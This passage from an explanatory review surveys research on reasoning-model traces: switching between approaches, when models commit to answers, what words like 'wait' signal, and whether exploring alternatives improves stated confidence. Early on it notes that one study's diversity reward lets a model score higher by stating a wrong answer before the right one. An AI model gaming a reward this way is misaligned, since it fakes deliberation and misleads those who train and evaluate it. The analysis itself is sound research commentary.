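Liang and colleagues then trained models to produce more transitions and more candidate answers. A correct final answer earned 2 points. Each transition earned 0.1, each candidate earned 0.1, each different candidate earned another 0.2 and each correct candidate another 0.3, with caps of 15 or 20 on each count. The researchers argue that the caps and the points for different answers discourage empty repetition, but the reward still favours repeating a correct answer over comparing several. Stating one correct answer ten times adds 10 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 10 × 0.3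 = 4.2 points to the 2 for a correct final answer, while stating four different answers once each, one of them correct, adds only 4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5.

The training improved accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 80.4% with the full method and 73.8% after similar training without the diversity reward. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 88.2% and 82.3%, but a simpler method that used unlabelled traces reached 85.9%. Removing the points for either candidates or transitions lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

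The annotators also counted how often the smaller model went from a wrong first candidate to a right final answer. On 50 problems from a standard mathematics test, the original model did so 3 times and the trained model 21 times. The original model also abandoned a correct candidate in 9 of the 50 traces, which the trained model never did. The increase in recoveries looks substantial, since Kang and colleagues found that they are rare by default.

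But some of it may be an artefact of the reward. The reported recovery rates imply that the first candidate was wrong in 14 of the original model's 50 traces and in 24 of the trained model's. Since the reward favours different answers, a model can score higher by writing a wrong answer before the right one. On the much harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the trained model gave a wrong first candidate less often than the original and still recovered more often. But that exam has only 30 problems, and the number of recoveries rose only from one to three.

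### Switching too soon

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, found a seemingly opposite pattern. They used a language model to split traces wherever a phrase such as "alternatively" marked a real change in the line of thought. On the 2024 AIME, reasoning models' wrong responses contained 225% more tokens than their right ones and 418% more switches, or roughly 60% more switches per token.

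Wang and colleagues call the problem "underthinking", meaning leaving a promising line of thought before it has led anywhere. In their main example, QwQ-32B-Preview starts a geometry problem by correctly identifying the equations as those of two ellipses. It drops the idea after 411 tokens, goes through 24 other thoughts and ends at token 7,681 with a guess.

Models also switch more on harder problems, so frequent switching could just mean that a model is stuck. To test this, the researchers gave two other reasoning models the correct answer and asked whether each abandoned thought could have led to it. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that could have.

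The 70% figure is probably too high. When Wang and colleagues tested this method on thoughts from responses with known outcomes, it wrongly accepted 18% of the bad ones. If errors within a response were fully independent, which is unlikely, a response made up of ten bad thoughts would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that the method accepts.

An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers lowered the scores of words like "alternatively" for the first 600 tokens of each new thought, making them about one-twentieth as likely relative to other words. They tried this on AIME problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark (MATH500).

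| Model and test | Switching words per trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |

Accuracy rose every time, which suggests that these models were switching too much. But larger reductions in switching didn't reliably bring larger gains. The largest gain came with the smallest reduction, and DeepSeek-R1 gained only 1 percentage point after its use of switching words fell by more than half. Either many of the switches were harmless, or the model kept switching but used different words to do it.

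Some changes of approach in a trace return to an idea the model has already considered. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1's traces have a regular structure in which the model defines the problem, breaks it down to reach an interim solution and then reworks that solution several times. Early rounds often introduce a new way to look at the problem, but many others repeat formulations the model has already examined, which the researchers call rumination. A trace with ten changes of approach may therefore contain only three distinct approaches.

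Marjanović and colleagues also found that each problem has a range of trace lengths in which DeepSeek-R1 does best, and that its accuracy is substantially lower beyond that range. A later comparison found such a range for Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss too. Qwen3 reasoned similarly to DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss reasoned very differently, so counts of switches in DeepSeek-R1 may be a poor guide to other models.

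### Why exploring can help when switching hurts

Suppose a problem has four plausible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes 1,000 tokens to complete. A model has 4,000 tokens. If it finishes each approach before starting the next, it will always find the one that works. If it tries only its first approach and spends the rest of its tokens checking it, it will succeed about one time in four. If it changes approach every 500 tokens and starts afresh each time, it will never succeed, even though its trace changes approach most often and may look like the broadest search.

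An alternative is useful only if the model takes it far enough to test it, and some tests take much less work than others. In the arithmetic puzzles, one line of calculation shows whether a combination reaches the target, so trying many takes little work. In a competition problem, an approach may need a page of algebra before it shows any sign of working. Forecasters had no way to test the scenarios they imagined for Tetlock's question about the break-up of Canada, and imagining more of them made their forecasts worse.

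Kim and colleagues increased exploration in a small model that, judging by their sample trace, explored little. Wang and colleagues reduced switching in models that already used up to 21 switching words per trace. Both changes raised accuracy, as one would expect if a moderate amount of exploration is best, but the models and tasks differ too much to show where the best amount lies.

The correlations can also have opposite signs because the studies made different comparisons. Liang and colleagues compared averages across models, and a better-trained model may both explore more and get more answers right. Wang and colleagues compared right and wrong responses from the same models, where extra switching often means the problem is hard. Hedging showed a similar reversal in the studies of human forecasters.

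None of these experiments varied only the number of rival answers. The surprise feature also brought more checks, the dialogues contained failed attempts, the diversity reward was also given for repetition, and the penalty on switching words affected new and old ideas alike. The experiments also measured accuracy, which can improve without stated confidence improving, and counted what was in the text, which may not match the answer the model has reached internally.

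## When a model settles on its answer

A model is committed to an answer when further reasoning no longer changes it. The wording of the trace doesn't always show this. A model can write "maybe it's the renewal job" when every likely continuation would still end with the backup as the answer, or write "so it's the backup" and switch to another cause a page later. Commitment also differs from confidence, since a model can keep the same answer throughout without ever giving it more than a 60% probability.

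The commitment boundary is the step after which the final answer no longer changes. Text before the boundary may be real deliberation. The model can still compare several hypotheses after it, but the comparison doesn't affect the answer. Counting perspectives or rival answers can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to measure the answer at many points in the trace.

### Forced early answers and probes

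The most common method cuts the trace short:

1. The model writes a full trace and a final answer.
2. The researcher keeps the trace up to a certain sentence, then adds a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. The model answers at once, and the researcher records how probable each answer was.
4. The researcher repeats this with longer and longer parts of the trace.

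Here are invented results for one more trace about the website that goes down every night:

| Share of trace kept | Latest sentence | Backup | Renewal job | Full disk | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (none) | 25% | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| 20% | "There are four possible causes." | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| 40% | "Old log files could fill the disk." | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| 50% | "But the disk is only 60% full." | 35% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
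| 60% | "The site stayed up on the night without a backup." | 92% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 80% | "Wait, maybe it's the renewal job." | 92% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | "No, that only runs on Sundays." | 95% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The forced answer is a full disk for the first 40% of the trace. At 50% it changes to the backup and doesn't change again, although the backup is only slightly more probable than two other causes. One more sentence then raises the backup's probability from 35% to 92%. A researcher would place the boundary at 50% if they looked for the last change of answer, or at 60% if they looked for the biggest jump in confidence. "Wait, maybe it's the renewal job" comes after both points and raises the renewal job's probability by only 2 percentage points.

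Forced answers depend on what the trace contains. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut traces from five open models into tenths and forced an answer after each tenth. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full one. Random tokens of the same length barely changed accuracy, and traces from other questions left it flat or lowered it. On 7–11% of the GPQA questions, though, the model was right with no trace and wrong after the full one.

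The other method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the eventual answer from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. A researcher records the activations from many traces and labels each trace with the answer the model eventually gave. The researcher then trains the probe on some questions and tests it on others, at successive points in each trace. A probe doesn't interrupt the model or add to its input, but it can pick up information that the model never uses.

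### The jump in confidence

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The questions came from two mathematics tests (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond.

The researchers found that confidence tends to jump. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise from a single sentence was a median of 4.6 times the next largest. They treat the sentence with the largest rise as the commitment boundary. Its position varied mainly with the model. It came after 13–23% of the tokens in gemma-4 and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test.

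The models often kept hedging and rechecking after the boundary, but this had almost no effect on the forced answer. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without influencing it.

They tested this by shifting some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 each. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the full trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95% of runs.

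The comparison is a little uneven, because the model still had the intact early reasoning in the second condition but had no intact reasoning to use in the first. The later text also had some effect on the answer. With half of its numbers changed, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs (against 27% for the early text). Some of those numbers probably restated the answer, so the model may have copied a corrupted one.

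Much of the text before the boundary seems to be deliberation. Scalena and colleagues define a mid-guess as a high-confidence forced answer that differs from the final one, like the full disk at 40% in the invented table. They counted at least one mid-guess in 1,789 of 4,366 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500. The median length was 428 tokens for traces with no mid-guess, 609 for those with one and 904 for those with more than one. Separate traces for the same problem also tended to share their mid-guesses, which suggests that mid-guesses are plausible wrong answers rather than noise from the interruption.

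The results apply only to the traces the researchers kept. They dropped any trace where the model was already right without reasoning, and any where the full trace raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. They also dropped traces where a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 can, because their measure of confidence could not distinguish the two answers. The rate of such collisions averaged about 9%, but reached 57% for gemma-4 on AIME 2025.

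These rules exclude questions a model can answer from memory, where it may settle on an answer before it writes anything. They also exclude traces that leave the model unsure, which matter most for honest uncertainty. Taken literally, the 50-point rule removes every trace that ends on a wrong answer, since the correct answer must end with a probability of at least 50%. The study therefore describes how models settle when reasoning works. The selection guarantees a large total rise in confidence, but not that most of the rise comes from one sentence.

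The same model's results were less clear-cut on a different task. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in each trace, they forced the model to choose one of the four directions, and they defined commitment as the point after which its preferred direction never changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace. Where the text also contained an explicit decision, the forced choice had settled before it in 99.87% of cases, typically 523 tokens earlier.

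But the preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, and the average probability of the eventual move rose gradually. An average can rise gradually even if every trace has a sharp jump, because the jumps come at different points, so the six changes are stronger evidence against single-step commitment. Such commitment may be more common when one deduction gives the answer than when several moves are reasonable.

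### Recall questions and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what they could read from the model with what a reader could learn from the text. They used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by having another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. Gemini could reply "N/A" if the trace had not yet indicated an answer.

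A probe on a single token's activations did little better than chance. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in the trace so far and combine the tokens' activations. They trained the probes on traces cut off at random points, so that a probe would work early in a trace as well as late.

On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before Gemini could. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose over a trace. A value near zero means that accuracy from the text rose about as fast as accuracy from the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012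 on GPQA Diamond.

They call the gap on easy questions "performative" reasoning. In one example, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't move. The trace compares several answers, but the comparison seems to have had no influence on the outcome. In another example, about printing part of a list in Python 3, the probe was 90% confident in an answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the model identified the difference between the versions.

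The researchers also had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These inflection points made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 MMLU-Redux traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the other 307.

The paper's abstract says that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The figures support a weaker claim, since confident traces still had them at almost half the rate of the others. Their timing was also inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common just after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA Diamond, and for gpt-oss-120b inflection points tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially when the researchers varied the window size or the size of shift they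 looked for. Backtracking is therefore a sign of some uncertainty in the trace overall, but a poor guide to when the answer changes.

### Task difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that early settling depends on how hard the task is, whereas Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. But the two papers measured different things. Scalena and colleagues located the biggest jump in confidence, and Boppana and colleagues measured how far the text lagged behind the activations. A model that settled early and stated its answer immediately would show an early jump in confidence with no lag.

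The selection of traces probably explains much of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer without reasoning, which removed most of the easy questions, where Boppana and colleagues found that models settled earliest. The harder questions that remained varied less in difficulty, so a comparison had less variation to detect.

Each paper also contains evidence for the other's view. On the same GPQA Diamond questions, Boppana and colleagues measured a gap of 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 but 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b. Scalena and colleagues found that traces with more mid-guesses were longer, and suggest that complex tasks may leave less room for performative reasoning. The model and the task probably both matter. A proper test would run the same models on recall and reasoning questions without dropping questions whose answers they already know.

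Difficulty also depends on the model, since one model may be able to recall an answer that another has to work out. Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer on MMLU-Redux could be read at the start of the trace in the largest DeepSeek model, but only with accuracy barely above chance in a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Leanings before the reasoning

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a question that a model gets wrong with or without a trace. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The user has to drive because the car needs to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. The sampled error rate was between 85% and 100% in every version of the prompt. A long trace hardly helped, although 9 of the 10 correct answers came from runs with one.

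To look for an earlier decision, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. On activations from just before Qwen3-8B stated its recommendation, the oracle output "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on activations from unrelated prompts. It also output "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving.

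The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At the start of the response, before any reasoning, the oracle's reading was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended with that answer, and the increase over the course of the response was not statistically significant. The oracle is itself a version of Qwen3-8B, so it may have recovered the question from the activations and given its own answer. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how it was asked. In a check where the answer had already begun to appear, it was right in 2 of 16 runs when Jo asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

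The five runs that leaned towards walking and ended with driving also show that an early leaning doesn't commit the model to an answer. Jo cites stronger evidence from Cox and colleagues (2026), who on most of their tasks could predict the answer from activations before any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards a different answer, the final answer changed in more than half of cases. An early leaning can therefore influence the final answer, but the answer can still change.

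### When a readable answer isn't final

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) directly tested a further problem with probes. When a model is about to name a candidate answer, its activations have to contain whatever it needs to produce that name. A probe can detect this information and make it look as if the model has decided, when it is only about to mention a possibility.

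Han and colleagues trained two probes of the same design at the same points, just before a trace first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had mentioned the right one. One probe predicted the next candidate to appear, and the other predicted the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B on artificial logic puzzles, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against about 23% by chance. The second was right 22.1% of the time, against about 19% by chance, so it could barely detect the final answer, even though the model went on to answer correctly in all of these traces. When the researchers swapped in activations from just before a different name, the model wrote that name next in 70% of cases. Its final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

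The result doesn't carry over to every setting. Han and colleagues used MMLU questions, long traces and an attention probe like Boppana and colleagues', and could read Qwen3-8B's final answer far better than the next option it would mention. The final-answer probe scored 63 percentage points above its baseline, and the next-option probe 23 points above its own. Before the trace had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was already 40 points above baseline. The early answer information on MMLU therefore covers more than which option the model will mention next. The two experiments differed in model, task, type of probe and positions, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

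Even a genuine early answer can be unstable. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave 100 addition problems to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model trained to write fairly short reasoning. The model got 98% right with no reasoning and 95% right after its complete trace, but only 17% right when forced to answer after two-thirds of the trace. It presumably still had the information it needed, but interrupting it in the middle of a column of digits is likely to produce a partial result.

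Dalton also used a strict definition of commitment that required the forced answer to be correct at one point and at every later one. On longer sums, at most 19% of traces met this definition by the halfway point, for any combination of model version and number of digits. The definition misses models that settle early on a wrong answer.

Forced answers can suggest that a model is undecided when its eventual answer is fairly secure. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compared forced answers with the answers a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached when it kept reasoning. At 90 points where the model's forced answer was correct, they inserted a sentence that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced right after the insertion were correct in only 32% of cases. When the model kept reasoning instead, it finished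 with the correct answer in 94% of cases, almost the same as without the insertion.

The most direct test of commitment is to let the model continue several times from the same point. Zhou and colleagues ran four continuations from each of 379 points where the forced answer was correct. At 348 of them, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At 12 of the points, the original trace had gone on to end with a wrong answer, and only 48% of the new continuations from those points ended with the correct one. Running continuations takes a lot of compute, but it measures whether further reasoning changes the answer, which probes and forced answers can only approximate.

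### What a reader can infer from "wait" and "maybe"

Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" before and after the boundary. The rates were similar, and no word's rate changed in the same direction in all three models. A reader therefore can't tell from a word like "wait" whether the model has settled on its answer.

The word "wait" can serve different purposes at different points in a trace. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the correct answer along each trace and found the point where it rose most. They call a "wait" before this point a "rethink", which tends to extend or revise the reasoning, and one after it a "recall", which tends to introduce a check. Someone who has only the text can't use this distinction, because it depends on first finding where the probability jumped.

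Frequent use of "wait" is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Hwang and colleagues measured how likely a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs was to start each new paragraph with the word. The probability averaged 15% in traces that ended in a correct answer and 26% in those that didn't. Hard questions probably explain much of this difference. When the researchers suppressed "wait" and other words associated with wrong answers, the model's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, so at least some of these words seem to lead to useful reasoning.

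How much a "wait" means also depends on how developers trained the model. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training of many open models and found that it comes mostly from training data. In 18 cases, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 43 percentage points, but only one of the 18 models started using the word. Of 14 models that had also hardly ever written it, 13 started using it after training on written reasoning traces. A model can thus learn to reason better without writing "wait", and a model that writes it often may have learned the habit from its training data.

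Kou and colleagues then tested whether a model writes "wait" in response to real mistakes. They gave a version of Olmo-3 correct steps from a solution, either unchanged or with one arithmetic error added, and let it continue. It wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. Before reinforcement learning, the model's rates were 47.1% and 19.9%.

The word "wait" is clearly related to errors, but false alarms are common. Suppose 10% of a model's steps contain a mistake. At the later rates, 7.4% of all steps would contain a mistake and be followed by "wait", while 22.9% would be correct and still be followed by it, so only about a quarter of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong.

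There is less evidence about whether "maybe" appears before or after the model settles on its answer. Pandey and colleagues found that hedges help predict errors, but an error can be likely even when the model would give the same wrong answer every time.

The text after "wait" is more informative than the word itself. If the trace then reaches a different answer and the model gives that as its final answer, the model can't have been committed to its earlier answer when it wrote "wait". If the answer stays the same, the text alone doesn't show whether the model considered an alternative it might have chosen or had already settled before it went through the options, as in the "New World Order" trace.

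## Whether exploring alternatives improves stated confidence

Exploring alternatives can change how confident a model should be even when its answer stays the same. Suppose a model initially gives the backup a 40% chance of being the cause of the nightly crash and three other causes 20% each. If the logs rule out one of the others, the backup's chance rises to 40 ÷ 80, or 50%. If they rule out two, it rises to 67%, and if they rule out all three, to nearly 100%. A trace that only explains how a backup could crash the site gives no basis for choosing among these figures.

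Considering several hypotheses in a trace is supposed to make a model's stated confidence more honest. Each rival to the model's answer gives it a reason to revise its confidence, upwards if the rival fails a test and downwards if it survives. This works only if the trace contains rivals and the model adjusts its stated confidence in response to them.

Rival answers may be fairly rare. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, sampled traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. The models proposed an answer six to ten times per trace on average, depending on the model, but proposed more than one distinct answer in only 11–16% of traces. These figures exclude tentative guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X", so they would miss a rival that the model raises and drops, like Pericles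 in the Cleisthenes trace.

### Reasoning models against their counterparts

The main evidence for the claim comes from Yoon and colleagues, who compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two hard multiple-choice tests. They prompted each model to solve the problem, assess its own reasoning and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

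The researchers count 33 of 36 comparisons in which the reasoning model was better calibrated. In the other three, the non-reasoning model had a higher AUROC. The appendix contains a fourth exception, in which the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions (0.105 against 0.094). The main tables also give identical results to three decimal places for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all six datasets. This is almost certainly a copying error, so only 30 of the 36 comparisons are clearly separate. The overall pattern holds despite both problems.

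Better calibration could be a side effect of better answers. A model that always states 90% confidence becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The factual questions are the best check on this, because reasoning hardly changes accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen got 72.7% right and its non-reasoning counterpart got 71.8%, but R1-Distill-Qwen had a much lower ECE (0.042 against 0.129). On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its counterpart but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC.

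Yoon and colleagues then cut traces at every tenth of their length and made the model give an answer and a confidence level at each point. In the reasoning models, calibration improved steadily as the trace went on. In the non-reasoning models there was mostly no trend, and where there was one, calibration tended to get worse. This is what one would expect if the reasoning itself supplies grounds for adjusting confidence, although interrupting the model may also affect the confidence it states.

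The researchers also gave three non-reasoning models three examples of slow thinking from R1-Distill-Qwen. All three models became better calibrated on both factual datasets. GLM-4 improved most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029. Part of that drop comes from the baseline, a two-step prompt that suited GLM-4 badly (with the ordinary prompt, its ECE was 0.084). The other two models' ECE fell less, from 0.135 to 0.091 and from 0.118 to 0.096. R1-Distill-Qwen's traces typically contain both hedges and alternatives, so we can't tell from this experiment which the models benefited from copying.

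### Removing the hedges and removing the alternatives

An ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, comes closer to separating the two. Yoon and colleagues took R1-Distill-Qwen's own traces on the factual questions and had GPT-4.1 edit them. One edit removed or rephrased hedges but kept the rest of the reasoning. The other removed alternatives, refinements and backtracking, and kept only the text that directly supported the final answer. The model then read the edited trace and gave an answer and a confidence level. These are the results on TriviaQA:

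| Trace the model read | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the final self-assessment | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Accuracy barely changed between the four versions with a trace, so the alternatives affected the model's confidence and not its answers. The model's ECE was slightly worse with the alternatives removed from the trace than with no trace. The self-assessment, in which the model discusses how confident it should be, made comparatively little difference.

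Yoon and colleagues conclude that alternatives and backtracking matter most, but their two edits seem to overlap. In the one example they print, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, the version without alternatives has no hedges either. If that is typical, the effect of the alternatives is the difference between the two edited versions. On TriviaQA, removing the hedges raised ECE by 0.067, and removing the alternatives as well raised it by another 0.052. On NonambigQA, the increases were 0.067 and 0.079. By this measure, hedges and alternatives contributed about equally.

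The other measures do favour the alternatives. On TriviaQA, removing hedges hardly changed the Brier score, while removing the alternatives as well raised it from 0.154 to 0.179. On NonambigQA, both changes worsened the Brier score, but removing the alternatives worsened it by more than twice as much. AUROC rose when hedges were removed and fell sharply when the alternatives were removed too. The simplest reading is that hedges mainly lower the model's confidence in all its answers, which helps if it is overconfident, and that alternatives help it identify doubtful answers.

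### Why AUROC rose without hedges

Yoon and colleagues found that, without hedges, the model gave almost every TriviaQA answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Both numbers were too high, but they separated the answers well, since those at 95% were generally right and those at 65% were generally wrong.

Here is an invented case with twenty answers, 14 of them right:

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
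|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hedges | 80%: 8 of 10 right | 60%: 6 of 10 right | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| Without hedges | 95%: 12 of 14 right | 65%: 2 of 6 right | 0.16 | 0.189 | 0.76 |

As in the real data, ECE gets worse, AUROC improves and the Brier score improves slightly. Someone who knew the model's record could read "65%" as "one in three" and would prefer the version without hedges, but it would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value.

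The researchers attribute the higher AUROC to using two confidence levels instead of many. That can't be the whole explanation, because merging levels normally discards information. The finer distinctions in the original must have been partly noise, which is plausible because models hedge inconsistently and often keep hedging after they have settled on an answer.

The editing also complicates the results, because removing hedges can strengthen the evidence in a trace as well as simplify its wording. In the Order of the Elephant example, "I'm pretty sure it's a Danish order" becomes "It is a Danish order", and a remark that the model can't recall any similar Norwegian or Swedish order becomes a statement that there are none. In a check of 100 traces without hedges, 91 were accepted. All 100 of the checked traces without alternatives were accepted, but those traces are also much shorter and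 lack the original checking steps. Comparing them with traces that had the same amount of repetitive text removed instead would help show whether removing the alternatives in particular made the difference.

### How far the result extends

The ablation tested only R1-Distill-Qwen, on two factual datasets. Even the unedited model rarely stated a confidence below 55%. This does little harm on TriviaQA, but on NonambigQA, where the model got only 49% right, its ECE was 0.195. Considering alternatives made the model less overconfident, but it still rarely said that its answer was probably wrong.

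The benefit also depends on how the model is asked to state its confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a percentage directly, without the ten labelled levels, three of the four reasoning models they tested had a higher ECE on NonambigQA than their non-reasoning counterparts (0.306 against 0.217 for GLM-Z1). All four still had a higher AUROC on both datasets. The improvement in discrimination therefore seems more robust than the improvement in calibration.

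More reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. Adding "Wait," to the end of a finished trace to make the model continue didn't consistently help, and larger reasoning budgets can increase overconfidence, as Mei and colleagues and *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) report.

### Does the number respond to the trace?

Later work by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, casts doubt on the mechanism. They studied two 4-billion-parameter models that take images as well as text, one of them trained for calibration. Keeping the answer fixed, they asked for a confidence score just before each phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck" and again after the sentence that followed. The score moved by no more than 2 percentage points in 78.5% of cases for the ordinary model and 49.0% for the calibrated one, and overall it did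 not tend to fall.

A single sentence after "wait" will often end before the check has found anything, so a steady score there may be reasonable. More worryingly, when Yang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a substantially different version, the distribution of scores hardly changed in 18–23% of cases for the ordinary model and 34–48% for the calibrated one. The models were small and the questions mathematical, so larger text models may behave differently. But training that improves calibration evidently doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the reasoning.

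Doubt can also cause exploration, the reverse of the proposed mechanism. Cheng and colleagues asked models for their confidence after each proposed answer and calculated the average difference in activations between high and low scores. Adding this difference to the activations partway through a trace led the models to propose about four fewer answers and write about 1,300 fewer tokens. Subtracting it led to nearly five more proposals, and accuracy changed little either way. A correlation between long, exploratory traces and low confidence may therefore only show that the model was unsure to begin with. Yoon and colleagues' ablation avoids this problem because it changes the text and then measures confidence.

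Stated confidence may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, both in four reasoning models and in four non-reasoning ones. Rejecting several weak alternatives could therefore raise a model's confidence by making it more committed to its answer, whether or not the rejections were sound.

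Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 explored several options in their traces, while gpt-oss and Magistral committed to one early. The models that explored kept a reasonable spread of probability over the answer letters A to D, and their calibration on that measure was as good as or better than that of their base models. The models that committed early put nearly all the probability on one letter. Stated confidence was poorly calibrated in most models, but the best results came from the gpt-oss family, which committed early. The families differ in many ways besides exploration, so these results don't refute Yoon and colleagues, but they do show that exploration can accompany better answer-letter probabilities without better stated confidence.

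Exploration also seems to do little for accuracy within a single model. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 mathematics problems and compared traces for the same problem. In the model's reasoning mode, traces that considered alternatives, cases or interpretations were right 4.8 percentage points more often than traces that didn't. For traces that expressed doubt, the difference was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The largest difference, 30.5 points, was for traces whose certainty matched the strength of their reasoning. That figure is hard to interpret because the language model that labelled the traces had access to the correct answers, and may have been more likely to label a confident trace overconfident when its answer was wrong.

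### Problems with many right answers

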